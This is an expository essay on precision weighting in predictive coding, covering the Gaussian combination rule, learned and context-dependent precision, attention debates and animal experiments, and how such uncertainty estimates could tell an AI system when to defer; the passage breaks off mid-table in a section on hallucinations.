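# Precision weighting in predictive coding as a model for when AI systems should abstain or defer

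## How expectation and evidence are combined by reliability

Predictive coding is a theory of perception in which the brain uses a model of its surroundings to predict what the senses will detect, then revises the model where the prediction is wrong. How much it revises the model depends on how reliable the incoming signal seems and how reliable the expectation was. Neuroscientists call this precision weighting. A clear view of an unexpected object should change a belief much more than a glimpse of the same object in the dark.

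Artificial neural networks face a similar problem. What a language model learned in training can conflict with the documents and user remarks it receives. Sometimes neither source is reliable enough, and it is better to abstain (give no answer) or defer (let a person or another system decide). Precision weighting is one way a network might make these choices, because it is already a theory of how much to rely on one source over another.

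### Predictions go down, errors come up

*Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2022) traces predictive coding to several older ideas, including unconscious inference and data compression. Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that perception is unconscious inference, because the brain receives only the effects of objects on the senses and has to work back to the likely causes. In data compression, an engineer can transmit video with less data by subtracting the previous frame from the new one and sending only the difference, since most of the background has not moved.

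In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built both ideas into a small simulation of the visual cortex. Each level of their network predicts the activity of the level directly below it and sends that prediction down. The lower level subtracts the prediction from its actual activity and sends the difference, the prediction error, back up. The higher level then changes its estimate to reduce the error and sends a new prediction, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle. The same errors also change the strengths of the connections, more slowly, which is how the network learns. Wiese and Metzinger point out in *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* that a prediction here need not concern the future. Mostly, a higher level predicts what the level below is doing now.

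The simulation attracted attention because it explained why some neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to a short bar but go quiet when the bar extends beyond the patch of the scene they cover. This behaviour is strange for a bar detector but makes sense for a neuron that signals error. Long continuous edges are common in natural scenes, so the higher level, which covers a wider area, predicts the middle of a long bar well and leaves little error. A short bar on its own is unusual, so the higher level fails to predict it and the error neurons fire.

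Friston (2005), in *A theory of cortical responses*, extended this design to the whole cortex and gave it a statistical basis. He cited anatomical evidence that connections between cortical areas generally run both ways, with many running backward. At the relay between the eye and the cortex, connections coming back from the cortex outnumber those going forward by about ten to one. In his version, each level's prediction serves as the starting assumption for the level below, and the hierarchy learns these assumptions from its input, so they don't have to be supplied from outside. Researchers still disagree about the wiring, including whether errors or predictions travel upward between areas, but every variant needs some units that hold estimates and others that register errors.

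Rao and Ballard's original 1999 model divided each error by a noise variance, but they chose the variances themselves and held them fixed. The network therefore could not estimate how reliable a signal was, or treat it as more reliable on one occasion than on another. Millidge and colleagues call precision absent from this model, which is slightly too strong because the equations did include the variances. Friston's version let the network learn them.

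### Prior, likelihood and posterior

*A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning* (Bogacz, 2017) introduces the statistics with a simple animal that has one light receptor and must judge the size of a piece of food from the amount of light the food reflects. The prior is what the animal believes about the food's size before the reading, based on its experience of how big food usually is. The likelihood is the probability of a particular light reading for each possible size. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. This gives the posterior, which is what the animal should believe after the reading.

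Expectation and evidence are each a spread of possible values, some more probable than others. In the simplest case, both are bell-shaped, or Gaussian. Two numbers describe such a curve completely: the mean, which is its centre, and the variance, which measures its width as the average squared distance from the mean. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a narrower curve has higher precision. An instrument whose readings typically stray 2 metres from the truth has a variance of 4 and a precision of 0.25.

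Friston (2019), in *Waves of prediction*, writes of the "precision or confidence" of a prediction error, as if the two were the same. In work on AI, however, confidence usually means a system's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. A system could have a good estimate of a signal's precision but a poor estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, or the reverse.

### The rule for two estimates

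Suppose the prior has mean *m* and precision *a*, and a single observation *x* measures the quantity directly with precision *b*. Assume also that the observation's noise is Gaussian and independent of any error in the prior. Which value *v* is most probable given both the prior and the observation?

Multiplying two Gaussian curves is the same as adding their logarithms, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is just a squared distance times minus half the precision. So, apart from a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

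−½ *a*(*v* − *m*)² − ½ *b*(*x* − *v*)².

The best estimate sits where this expression peaks, which is where its slope is zero:

*a*(*m* − *v*) + *b*(*x* − *v*) = 0.

Solving for *v* gives

*v* = (*am* + *bx*) / (*a* + *b*).

The posterior mean is an average of the expectation and the observation, each weighted by its precision. The posterior's precision is the sum of their precisions, *a* + *b*, so the combined estimate is more precise than either source, provided the two precisions are right.

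The same equation can take another form, which is closer to what predictive coding says the brain does:

*v* = *m* + *g*(*x* − *m*), where *g* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Here the new belief is the old belief plus a fraction *g* of the prediction error, called the gain. The gain runs from 0, where the observation changes nothing, to 1, where the observation replaces the prior. It depends on the precision of the observation relative to that of the prior, so doubling both precisions leaves it unchanged. A precise observation can therefore have little effect if the prior was already very precise, and even an imprecise one can change the belief substantially if there was hardly any prior belief.

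A brain or a network can reach the result of this division through small adjustments. In the scheme that Bogacz describes, one unit holds the current estimate and two others hold the errors, one measured against the prior and the other against the input. Each error, multiplied by its precision, pulls on the estimate, which moves until the two pulls cancel. At that point, the zero-slope condition above is met.

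The method also works when a simple average would give the wrong answer. In Bogacz's example, the animal sees an amount of light that grows with the square of the food's size. It expects a size of 3 and receives a light reading of 2, both with a variance of 1. The reading alone would imply a size of about 1.4. Although the variances are equal, the most probable size is about 1.6, well below the midpoint of 2.2, because food of size 3 should have produced a reading of 9, far from the 2 the animal received.

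### A worked example

Suppose a driver on a familiar road expects a parked van 20 metres past a bend. The expectation has a variance of 4, so it is typically accurate to within about 2 metres. The driver rounds the bend on a clear day, and the van looks to be 26 metres away. Eyesight in these conditions has a variance of 1.

The prior's precision is 1/4, or 0.25, and the observation's is 1. The gain is 1/(0.25 + 1), which is 0.8. The prediction error is 6 metres, so the estimate moves by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 metres, to 24.8 metres. The posterior precision is 1.25, so the variance is 0.8, slightly lower than the variance of 1 from eyesight alone.

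In fog, the van still looks 26 metres away, but the variance of that observation is now 16 and its precision only 0.0625. The gain falls to 0.0625/0.3125, or 0.2, so the estimate moves by just 1.2 metres, to 21.2. The observation still helps, reducing the variance from the driver's initial 4 to 3.2, but most of the belief now comes from memory. Friston describes the same shift in the brain, which can lower the precision of sensory signals in noisy or dark settings and so give prior expectations more influence.

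The final estimate falls where the two precision-weighted errors are equal. On the clear day it is 4.8 metres from the prior and 1.2 metres from the observation. Multiplying these distances by their precisions, 0.25 and 1, gives 1.2 for both. In fog the estimate is 1.2 metres from the prior and 4.8 metres from the observation, and both weighted errors are 0.3.

The variance of the result does not depend on how far apart the two sources are. If the van had appeared to be 60 metres away on the clear day, the rule would have given an estimate of 52 metres, again with a variance of 0.8. A disagreement of 40 metres between two sources that are supposedly accurate to within a metre or two should suggest that something is wrong with one of them. The basic rule ignores this because it takes both precisions as given. Learning precision from the size of past errors is one way to take such disagreements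 into account.

### Sight and touch

The classic test of this rule in people used sight and touch. Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four observers to judge the height of a simulated raised ridge, on average 55 millimetres tall, that they could see, feel, or both. The observers saw the ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots in a mirror and felt it through two force-feedback devices, which pushed back against the thumb and index finger as a solid ridge would. This setup let the experimenters make the two senses disagree. They also degraded vision by scattering the depths of the dots, using four levels of this noise, and added no noise to touch.

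They began by measuring each sense separately. On every trial, an observer met two ridges in turn and said which was taller. The threshold was the height difference an observer needed to judge correctly 84% of the time, and its square is proportional to the variance. For touch, the threshold was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For vision, it rose from 4% with no noise to 20% with the most noise. Before any test of both senses together, the rule therefore predicts that vision should carry about 0.8 of the weight when the dots are clean and about 0.15 when they are noisiest.

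In the main experiment, observers saw and felt the ridge at the same time, and in one of the two presentations the seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres. Ernst and Banks worked out how much each sense contributed by finding the ordinary ridge, with matching seen and felt heights, that seemed equally tall. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. Observers judged the ridge to be nearly its seen height when the dots were clean and nearly its felt height when they were noisy. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have reset the weights within the one second that each ridge was presented. They received no feedback, and none of them noticed the conflict between the senses.

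A shift in weights alone might not have been convincing evidence of averaging, because someone who relied on touch in some trials and vision in others, using the better one more often, could produce a similar shift on average. But averaging, unlike switching, can make a judgement more precise than the better source alone. Ernst and Banks measured the thresholds with both senses together and found that these were also close to the rule's predictions, which were lower than the threshold for either sense alone.

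This is good evidence that people can combine signals by reliability, though it supports only part of what predictive coding claims. Both signals came from the senses, and the analysis assumed a flat prior, one that favours no height over any other, so the experiment did not test how people combine an expectation with evidence. The conflicts between the signals were also small, at most 11% of the height, and Ernst and Banks thought that a larger discrepancy might lead the nervous system to discount one of the senses.

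Their other caution, which matters more for artificial networks, is that correct weighting does not require the brain to calculate a variance anywhere. For example, one group of neurons might respond to an object's height as seen and another to its height as felt, with each neuron preferring a particular height. A clear signal produces a sharp peak of activity across the group, and a noisy signal produces a broad one. Multiplying the two patterns produces a peak nearer to the sharper one, as the rule requires. The width of the combined pattern still carries information about reliability, but some further mechanism would have to use that information before it could affect anything besides the estimate. A network could therefore be very good at weighing its sources and still have no usable signal that its answer is poor.

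The rule always produces an estimate, even when both sources are very unreliable. In that case it returns their weighted average with a large variance, which a person or another part of the system has to act on. That variance is accurate only if the precisions used to calculate it are. If the driver fails to notice the fog and uses the clear-day gain of 0.8, the estimate is 24.8 metres with a calculated variance of 0.8, but the average squared error of estimates made this way is 10.4. The driver would have done better to ignore the view and trust memory, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed this. The example raises the question of whether a network that estimates reliability this way can tell when not to rely on its own estimates.

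## How a hierarchy estimates and uses its own precision

A network can avoid the mistake of the driver who failed to notice the fog by learning precision from the size of its errors. If a source is typically off by about 4 metres, its variance is probably about 16 square metres.

In predictive coding, this learning is part of the same process that settles on an estimate. Both lower the energy, which measures how improbable the network's current estimates and input are according to its own model.

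### The energy a network minimises

For a Gaussian prediction with precision *p*, the logarithm of the probability of an error *e* is −½ *p e*² + ½ log *p*, apart from a constant. The ½ log *p* is there because the area under the curve has to equal 1, so a narrower curve must also be taller. While the precisions stay fixed, this term has no effect on the best estimate, and the derivation of the rule for two estimates could leave it out. Once the network can change *p*, the term has to go back in. Adding up the errors at every level and reversing the sign gives the energy:

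*E* = ½ Σ *p e*² − ½ Σ log *p*.

The first sum adds up the precision-weighted squared errors. If the network minimised only this sum, it could reach a perfect score by setting every precision to zero, however bad its predictions were. The second sum prevents this because −log *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. A prediction with very low precision spreads its probability so widely that it gives almost none to the outcome that occurs.

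For a single error of 2, the energy is 2 when the precision is 1. Lowering the precision to 0.25 reduces the energy to about 1.19, but lowering it further to 0.01 raises the energy to about 2.32, even though the weighted squared error is almost zero.

### The best fixed precision

Suppose one precision has to serve for many cases, and let *M* be the mean of the squared errors. The average energy per case is then

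½ *pM* − ½ log *p*.

Its slope with respect to *p* is ½ *M* − 1/(2*p*), which is zero when

*p* = 1/*M*.

The best fixed precision is therefore one over the mean squared error. For errors of 1, −1, 3 and 1 metres, the mean square is 3 and the best precision is one third.

Bogacz derives the same result for the animal that judges the size of its food. In this model, the animal changes its variances only slightly after each item, because a single item is poor evidence about a variance. If the network minimised the energy completely for one error, it would set the precision to 100 after an error of 0.1 and to 0.01 after an error of 10. Small changes average over many items, so the learned variance eventually fluctuates around the right value.

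Noise and bad predictions both raise the mean squared error, so a high value could come from either. If a network's predictions are always 2 metres too low and the noise has a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 5. It would also be 5 if the predictions had no such bias and the noise had a variance of 5. A low learned precision is a reason for caution in both cases, but only in the first could the network improve by learning more.

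Very small errors also cause trouble because, as Bindra and Panwar (2026) point out in *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks*, the best precision has no upper limit if the errors vanish. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly would therefore learn an enormous precision, even if it does worse on new data. Friston's model avoids this by keeping estimated variances at or above 1. Bogacz explains that this limit also keeps the network working, because the units that compute errors cannot settle when the variance is zero.

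Precision can grow without limit even when the errors are not zero. Bindra and Panwar studied simple linear networks in which every level repeatedly re-estimates its precision from the same item. The level with the lowest precision absorbs most of the error, which lowers its relative precision further, so it absorbs even more in the next round. In the simplest case they analyse, two equally large levels that begin with 60% and 40% of the weighted squared error would reach 69% and 31% after one round, and 99.8% and 0.2% after four. Bindra and Panwar show that a prior on the precisions keeps them within bounds and stops one level from absorbing all the error. Because precision is itself an estimate, a network needs a prior for it when evidence is scarce.

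### Predicting precision along with content

If a network learns a single precision for vision, that value is an average over clear and foggy days. In *Confidence and second-order errors in cortical circuits*, Granier, Petrovici and colleagues (2024) designed a network whose precision can vary from case to case. As in ordinary predictive coding, each level predicts the activity of the level below it, but it also predicts how precise that prediction will be.

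The higher level predicts a mean and a precision through separate sets of connections. If *r* is the activity of the higher level, the predicted mean is *Wr* and the predicted precision is *Ar*, where *W* and *A* are tables of connection strengths. The network learns both tables slowly, but the predicted precision changes as soon as the higher level's activity does. Granier and colleagues call this precision "confidence", but note that they don't mean the everyday feeling of being sure.

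The driver's brain might have one unit that is active on clear days and another that is active in fog. If the connections that set the precision of eyesight have a strength of 1 from the first unit and 0.0625 from the second, switching between the units changes the precision immediately, with no new learning.

The scheme depends on the higher level recognising the situation. Suppose the driver cannot tell whether there is fog, and both units are half active. The predicted precision is then the average of 1 and 0.0625, or about 0.53, which corresponds to a variance of about 1.9. But if fog and clear air are equally likely, the average squared error of eyesight is 8.5. The network adds precisions in proportion to activity, so the higher precision for clear air dominates the sum. Uncertainty about the context therefore makes the source look much more reliable than it is.

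### Two gains

Each level in this network is pulled from two sides, by the prediction from above and by its own errors in predicting the level below. Precision enters twice. Let *a* be the precision of the prediction from above and *b* the precision of the level's own prediction about the level below. For a single unit with activity *u*, which receives a prediction *m* from above and predicts a signal *x* directly, the activity changes in proportion to

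(*m* − *u*) + (*b*/*a*)(*x* − *u*).

The hierarchy divides the influence of errors from below by the precision of the prediction from above. Granier and colleagues give the example of recognising trees. In a forest, the context predicts trees very precisely, so a slightly odd shape does little to change the belief that a tree is there. On a city street, the prediction is less precise, so the same error changes the belief more.

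The errors from a level's predictions are multiplied by the precision of those predictions. For example, trees have a fairly consistent structure of trunk and branches, but their colour varies. A unit that represents a tree can therefore predict structure more precisely than colour, so an error about structure should have more influence on the judgement of whether the object is a tree.

Setting the expression above to zero gives the same precision-weighted average as the rule for two estimates, but each level of a hierarchy can now apply it with precisions the network predicts for the current situation. In a chain of three levels, when the top level predicts a higher precision for the middle one, errors from the bottom level affect the middle level less, and errors from the middle level affect the top level more.

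An earlier simulation shows how the dividing gain can pick out an object. Kanai, Komura and colleagues (2015), in *Cerebral hierarchies*, gave a predictive coding network a noisy image in which an object had the same average brightness as its background and differed only in how much the brightness varied from point to point. A higher level predicted the precision of the expectations at each place in the image. The network lowered this precision over the object, which gave incoming signals more influence there, and raised it over the background, where it largely ignored the input. It separated the object from the background.

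Granier and colleagues also tested how well networks could combine a prior with noisy data when the reliability of both kept changing. They compared four methods: the ideal Bayesian calculation, their own network, a network that knew only the average precisions, and one that ignored precision. They describe their network's performance as approximately Bayes-optimal, but they gave it the true variance of the prior and the correct connections for predicting the precision of the data. The test therefore measured how well the network used good precision estimates, which a network would still have to learn.

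### Second-order errors

To learn precision, the network needs to compare the size of error it expected with the size that occurred. Granier and colleagues define the second-order error as

*d* = ½(1/*p* − *e*²),

or half of the expected variance minus the squared error. This is also the slope of the energy with respect to precision, with the sign reversed, so moving *p* in the direction of *d* lowers the energy.

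Suppose the expected variance is 1. If the prediction misses by 3, the second-order error is ½(1 − 9) = −4. The error was much larger than expected, so the precision should fall. If the prediction misses by only 0.5, the second-order error is ½(1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and the precision should rise slightly. An error of exactly 1 leaves the precision unchanged. It doesn't matter whether the prediction was too high or too low, because the calculation squares the error.

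A network that learns this way can lower its precision quickly after one large error, but it raises it slowly over many ordinary cases. With an expected variance of 1, a second-order error can never exceed 0.5, even when the prediction is perfect, but it has no lower limit and falls further below zero as large prediction errors grow. It would take about eleven prediction errors of 0.5 to cancel the effect of one prediction error of 3.

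The learning rule changes each connection in *A* by a small learning rate multiplied by the second-order error and by the activity of the higher unit:

change in *A* = learning rate × *d* × *r*.

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a fully active unit, the error of 3 would lower a connection from 1 to 0.96, and the error of 0.5 would raise it from 1 to 1.00375. A connection from an inactive unit does not change, so mistakes in fog affect the precision the network has learned for fog but not its precision for clear days. The connections stop changing, on average, when the expected variance in each context matches the mean squared error in that context. This is the same result as for the best fixed precision, applied to each context separately.

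Precision cannot be negative, but a simple version of the rule could push it below zero. Granier and colleagues prevent this by starting all the connections in *A* with positive values and multiplying each change by the connection's current strength, so a connection changes more slowly as it approaches zero.

The rule for *W*, which carries the predicted means, multiplies the ordinary error by its precision before changing the connection. An error of a given size therefore leads to a larger correction after a high-precision prediction than after a vague one, when it may just be noise.

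Kanai and colleagues had already described a similar comparison, in which expected precision falls when the weighted squared errors are too large and rises when they are too small. Granier and colleagues turned the comparison into an error signal that travels up the hierarchy, and they tested the learning rule in networks with 100 units at each of two levels. Each pattern of activity at the higher level had its own means and variances for activity at the lower level. The networks learned the correct precisions, including when many of the patterns shared units.

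However, the simulation made learning the precisions easier by measuring errors from the true means. In practice, a network has to learn the means and precisions at the same time, and early mistakes in its predictions will make the world look noisier than it is.

### Two classes with the same mean

Second-order errors can also change what the network infers. Readings of an edge's angle at 38, 40 and 42 degrees have the same mean as readings at 10, 40 and 70 degrees. If one context usually produces consistent readings and another produces scattered ones, the network can identify the context from the amount of scatter alone.

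Granier and colleagues built a classification task around this idea. They drew 1,000 points from each of two classes on a plane. Both classes had the same centre, but one had a variance of 3 in each direction and the other a variance of 1/3, so points from the second class tended to lie closer to the centre.

The network had two units for a point's coordinates and, directly above them, two units for the classes. During training, both levels were set to the correct values, and the network learned to predict a mean and a precision for each class. During testing, the network received only the coordinates. The class units started at equal values, and whichever was more active after settling gave the answer.

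Ordinary predictive coding cannot solve this task, because it picks the class whose predicted mean is closest to the point, and here both classes have a mean of zero. The network with second-order errors could solve it through its precision connections, which have to carry all the information because the connections for ordinary errors have no useful strength.

After training, the connections for precision have strengths close to 3 for the narrow class and one third for the wide class. At the start of a test, both class units are at 0.5, so the predicted precision is about 1.67 and the expected variance is 0.6. For an example point at (0.2, 0.2), the squared error in each direction is 0.04, and the second-order error is ½(0.6 − 0.04) = 0.28. This positive signal goes up through the same connections and excites the narrow class unit nine times as much as the wide one. For a point at (2, 2),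 the squared error is 4 and the second-order error is −1.7. This negative signal suppresses the narrow unit nine times as much as the wide one, so the wide unit ends up more active.

The classes overlap, so no method could classify every point correctly. If both variances were known exactly, the best rule would assign every point inside a circle of radius 1.28 around the centre to the narrow class, and it would be right about 84% of the time. An ordinary neural network with a hidden layer could also learn this circle. The experiment is best read as evidence that the size of an error carries information that standard predictive coding discards, and that a very small network can use it.

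Granier and colleagues give each input its own precision but do not account for errors that occur together. This simplification matters if their network is to be a model for larger systems. If two sources share a mistake, perhaps because one copied the other, the network would treat them as independent evidence, and its confidence in the result would be too high. The proposed mapping of the model onto particular types of cortical neuron still needs experimental tests.

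### Fixed, slowly learned and context-dependent precision

Researchers use "precision" for three different things in these networks, the simplest of which is a constant. According to *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (Baskakovs, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026), the large majority of predictive coding networks for machine learning fix every precision at 1. The energy then reduces to a sum of unweighted squared errors, and the network treats all its signals as equally reliable.

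In Friston's model and Bogacz's tutorial, precision is a parameter that the network learns slowly. Bogacz places the variances in the connections between neurons, because the animal has to keep them throughout its life, and the current estimates in the neurons' activity, which can change with every new input. Millidge and colleagues object that the noise in a signal can change very quickly, and so can attention, which many neuroscientists explain as a change in precision. Slow changes in connections could track the average noise but could not keep up with either.

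Millidge and colleagues raise a further difficulty about attention. Precision learned by minimising the energy reflects how variable a signal is, not how much it matters. A strobe light and a constant bright block of colour both attract attention, although only the strobe light is highly variable. Learned variance also wouldn't explain why people attend to what their current task requires. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain might have separate expectations about precision, which it updates using the observed variance, but say the mathematics still has to be worked out.

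Granier and colleagues' precision is of the third kind, a value that changes with context. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Baskakovs and colleagues use, also makes precision change during use.

Suppose half of all the driver's trips are in fog, and the driver's memory always has a variance of 4. A single learned variance for eyesight would settle at 8.5, the average of 1 and 16, giving a precision of 0.118. The table compares the variance the driver would calculate for the final estimate with the estimates' actual mean squared error.

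| Precision of eyesight | Clear: calculated variance | Clear: actual squared error | Fog: calculated variance | Fog: actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| Learned slowly, 0.118 | 2.72 | 1.95 | 2.72 | 3.49 |
| Set by context, 1 or 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Slow learning avoids the worst errors in fog but makes estimates much less accurate on clear days. The driver's estimated variance would be exactly right on average, since the mean of 1.95 and 3.49 is 2.72, but it would be 2.72 on every drive. A driver who asked a passenger for help whenever the variance exceeded 3 would therefore never ask, and with a threshold of 2.5 would always ask. No threshold could separate the foggy drives from the clear ones.

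With context-dependent precision and a threshold of 3, the driver asks in fog and otherwise relies on their own judgement, so only this third kind of precision could support case-by-case deference. A slowly learned precision could still justify a standing policy, such as always getting a second opinion on readings from a faulty camera.

Even with constant precisions, a network's calculated variance can differ between cases when the relation between a cause and its signal is curved. Reflected light, for example, responds more strongly to changes in food size at some sizes than at others. But a constant precision would still miss a change in noise. The network could also defer whenever its raw prediction error was large, which would catch some failures. However, a 3-metre error that is alarming on a clear day is unremarkable in fog, and the network needs a context-dependent precision to tell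 the two cases apart.

Granier and colleagues' network settles on a single best estimate and does not represent the spread of other plausible answers around it. To decide when to defer, it would need a way to combine the precisions at its levels into a measure of uncertainty about the final answer.

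## Whether the brain works this way, and what happens when precision is misjudged

A network can learn precision and use it, but this doesn't show that brains do the same. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about how much of the brain's activity precision weighting can explain. Their dispute affects the case for using precision weighting in AI, because the model is more attractive if a working brain already depends on it.

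### Attention and precision

Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, proposed that attending to something means inferring how precise its signals are. On this view, a person who attends to one part of a scene gives more weight to prediction errors from that part. Feldman and Friston used simulated neurons to reproduce some effects of directing attention to a place.

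The theory works well for a standard laboratory task in which an arrow on a screen points to where a target will probably appear. Viewers learn that signals from the indicated place tend to be reliable, so they raise the gain there before the target appears and detect it faster. Similarly, a sudden bang attracts attention because people have learned that large, abrupt errors are usually precise.

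Searching for an object is harder to explain. Ransom and Fazelpour, in *Three Problems for the Predictive Coding Theory of Attention*, consider someone looking for lost keys. If the searcher's hypothesis is "this is my keyset", everything except the keys produces a large error, and a higher gain on those errors would draw attention to the wrong objects. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher who defends the theory, replied that the weights are relative, so raising the gain for key-like features lowers it for everything else and reduces the clutter's influence. The clutter still draws some attention, which Hohwy thinks is why searching a crowded picture for one character is so tiring.

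People can also attend to a fingernail simply by deciding to. In *Attention in the predictive mind*, Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017) argued that the theory cannot account for such choices. Attending to any object would make its signals more precise, so expecting precision gives no reason to pick one object over another. In *Predictions, precision, and agentive attention*, Clark replied that this objection attributes voluntary attention to desires without analysing them. Supporters of the theory treat desires as a kind of prediction, so a desire might change precision as other predictions do. That would answer the objection, but supporters would still have to explain where the desire came from.

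The most damaging objection concerns important but rare events. Ransom and Fazelpour describe someone walking past a yard where an unfriendly Doberman is loose one day in twenty. The walker always watches the fence, although the dog is probably not there and the fence is a poor source of information about it. Hohwy answered that a walker certain of the one-in-twenty pattern would have no reason to look on the other 19 days, but one unsure how the pattern might change would. Precision can reflect this kind of uncertainty.

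This reply works if the walker knows which days are the other 19. If the walker knows only the frequency, looking can still be worthwhile. Suppose a glance takes 1 unit of effort and prevents a fright as bad as spending 100. With a 5% chance of the dog, the glance saves 5 units on average. The walker should look because being wrong would be so much worse than glancing, even if the odds are known exactly.

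In *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing* (2020), Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues develop this point into a general distinction between precision and value. They imagine a button that pays a reward on only 1% of presses. The low success rate should reduce attention to the task, but a reward of $1,000 would plausibly increase it. They also consider Mark Miller and Andy Clark's proposal that loops through deeper parts of the brain let value influence precision estimates. Ransom and colleagues accept that brain regions involved in emotion can change gain, but say this doesn't show that the change reflects precision.

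The objection seems right against the claim that attention is nothing but precision. Precision could still be one of several influences on attention, and Ransom and colleagues suggest adding a separate term for expected reward or loss. A system that decides when to defer would need the same term, since a 5% chance of error may be acceptable in a film recommendation but not in a drug dose.

### Can adjustable gain explain any result?

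If attention, noise and expectation can all change the gain, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Bowman, Collins and colleagues examined this problem in *Is predictive coding falsifiable?* (2023), using the brain's electrical response to a stimulus. In the simplest version of predictive coding, this response reflects prediction error, so unexpected stimuli should produce larger responses than expected ones. They often do, but some experiments find the reverse.

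In one such experiment, a face appeared every 133 milliseconds, and viewers looked for a particular famous face. The target appeared 12 times in a block, while most of the other faces, drawn from a set of 560, appeared only once. The target was therefore the most expected face, but it produced a large response and the others produced hardly any.

A supporter could explain this as the brain assigning higher precision to the target. Suppose an expected stimulus leaves an error of 1 and an unexpected one leaves an error of 4. With a gain of 1 for both, the responses are 1 and 4. If the gain for the expected stimulus is 8, they become 8 and 4. A researcher who can choose the gain after seeing the result can fit either order, unless the expected stimulus leaves no error. Bowman and colleagues showed the same reversal in a simulated circuit. The unexpected stimulus produced the larger response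 when precision was set to zero, but the expected stimulus did when its precision was raised to 0.54.

However, they argue that the theory is still falsifiable, because raising the gain makes a neuron respond faster as well as more strongly. If high precision causes the larger response to an expected stimulus, the response should also peak earlier. A larger response without an earlier peak would count against the precision explanation, and could instead mean that the brain had recruited more neurons.

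The existing evidence on timing is weak. In an earlier experiment with degraded speech, some of the same researchers found larger responses to expected speech when listeners paid attention, but no sign of the change in timing that precision should cause. The data were only about two to four times more likely without such a change than with one, and the researchers had not designed the experiment to test for it. Another prediction has better support. If clear signals and attention both raise the same precision, attention should help most when the signal is noisy. Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu found this pattern in four observers in 2000, although performance on the clear images may have already reached its limit.

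Bowman and colleagues' timing test also assumes that precision changes how quickly neurons respond. A defender of predictive coding could reject that assumption and propose another way for the brain to scale its errors. Fixing the precisions before looking at the result is a better safeguard. Ernst and Banks did this with sight and touch, so their result could easily have contradicted the weighting rule. Experimenters studying neurons can do something similar by controlling how variable a stimulus is.

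### A proposed circuit and a test in mice

In *Uncertainty-modulated prediction errors in cortical microcircuits* (2025), Wilmes, Petrovici and colleagues worked out how a small patch of cortex could divide prediction errors by their variance. In their example, a mouse hears a sound and then feels something move its whiskers. The strength of the movement varies around an average, more so after some sounds than others.

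Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, carry the errors. A firing rate cannot be negative, so one group of these cells responds when the movement is stronger than expected and another when it is weaker. In the model, inhibitory neurons called somatostatin cells do the subtraction that produces the error, and others called parvalbumin cells divide the error by the variance.

The parvalbumin cells learn the variance from experience. For errors where the movement is stronger than expected, each cell receives the movement's actual strength minus its average strength, which the somatostatin cells supply. If the cell's activity grows with the square of this difference, its average activity is proportional to the variance. The connection from the sound to the cell gradually adjusts until the sound alone produces this average activity. The circuit can then set the gain before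 the whiskers move. Because the connections store the variances, one cell can hold different variances for different sounds.

In the simulations, movements had a standard deviation of 0.4 after one sound and 0.8 after another. The variances are 0.16 and 0.64, so an error of a given size should count four times as much after the first sound. Wilmes and colleagues also showed that this scaling lets the circuit learn a new average quickly when the input is consistent and avoid adjusting to noise when it is not.

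According to the assessment that the journal eLife published with the paper, the model is compelling but relies on many assumptions, and nobody has compared it directly with data. Some earlier findings are compatible with the model. In macaques, for example, neurons that were probably inhibitory fired more during uncertain periods. Researchers could test the model directly by recording parvalbumin cells and checking whether their activity follows the variance that each sound predicts.

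Several of the same researchers have tested a different prediction, about the error neurons. In *Differential modulation of positive and negative prediction errors by stimulus variability*, Leonardon, Kasavica and colleagues (2025) played mice one sound before a whisker stimulus with a fixed intensity of 50%, and another before a stimulus of 30%, 50% or 70%. The average intensity was the same after both sounds, but the second sound predicted the intensity of each stimulus less precisely. They then replaced some of the stimuli with a surprising stimulus of 90% or, in separate sessions, 10%, and measured activity in individual neurons.

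According to the circuit model, both kinds of error should produce weaker responses after the variable sound. For stimuli that were weaker than expected, the average response, measured as a change in fluorescence, did fall, from 8.4% after the fixed sound to 2.7% after the variable one. But for stimuli that were stronger than expected, the average response rose from 3.0% to 5.9%.

This is difficult to reconcile with Bayesian weighting, which treats errors in both directions alike. Both responses should have fallen if the mice took the variation to be noise, or risen if they took it as a sign that the world was changing. A brain that learned averages from these lopsided errors would get the averages wrong. Leonardon and colleagues could best explain their data by assuming that variability changed the strength of inhibition in opposite ways in the two groups of error neurons, but they did not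 record from inhibitory neurons.

The experiment has other limits. Each comparison used four mice, and the differences appeared only when the measurement began 0.65 seconds after the stimulus. The mice had no task, so the researchers could not tell whether the mice had learned what each sound predicted.

Other circuits might also be able to estimate precision. *Uncertainty estimation with prediction-error circuits* (Hertäg, Wilmes and Clopath, 2025) showed that a hierarchy of error neurons can estimate the uncertainty of both its input and its predictions. There is fairly good evidence that variability affects neural responses, but much less evidence that cortical neurons divide errors by their variance.

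### When expectations outweigh the evidence

Researchers have also used precision to explain hallucinations. In this account, the brain gives so much weight to its expectation of a voice or sound that the person hears it even in silence. In *Pavlovian conditioning-induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) tested this idea by teaching people to expect a tone whenever they saw a checkerboard.

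They first measured how loud a tone had to be for each person to detect it against white noise. The main task had 12 blocks of 30 trials. At the beginning, the checkerboard usually came with a tone at the person's threshold. Later, more of the tones were too quiet to hear reliably, and a growing number of trials had no tone. Participants pressed a button to say whether they had heard a tone and held it down longer when they were more confident.

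The 59 participants belonged to four groups, which allowed the researchers to separate hearing voices from having a psychotic illness:

| | Heard voices | Did not hear voices |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed psychotic illness | 15 | 14 |
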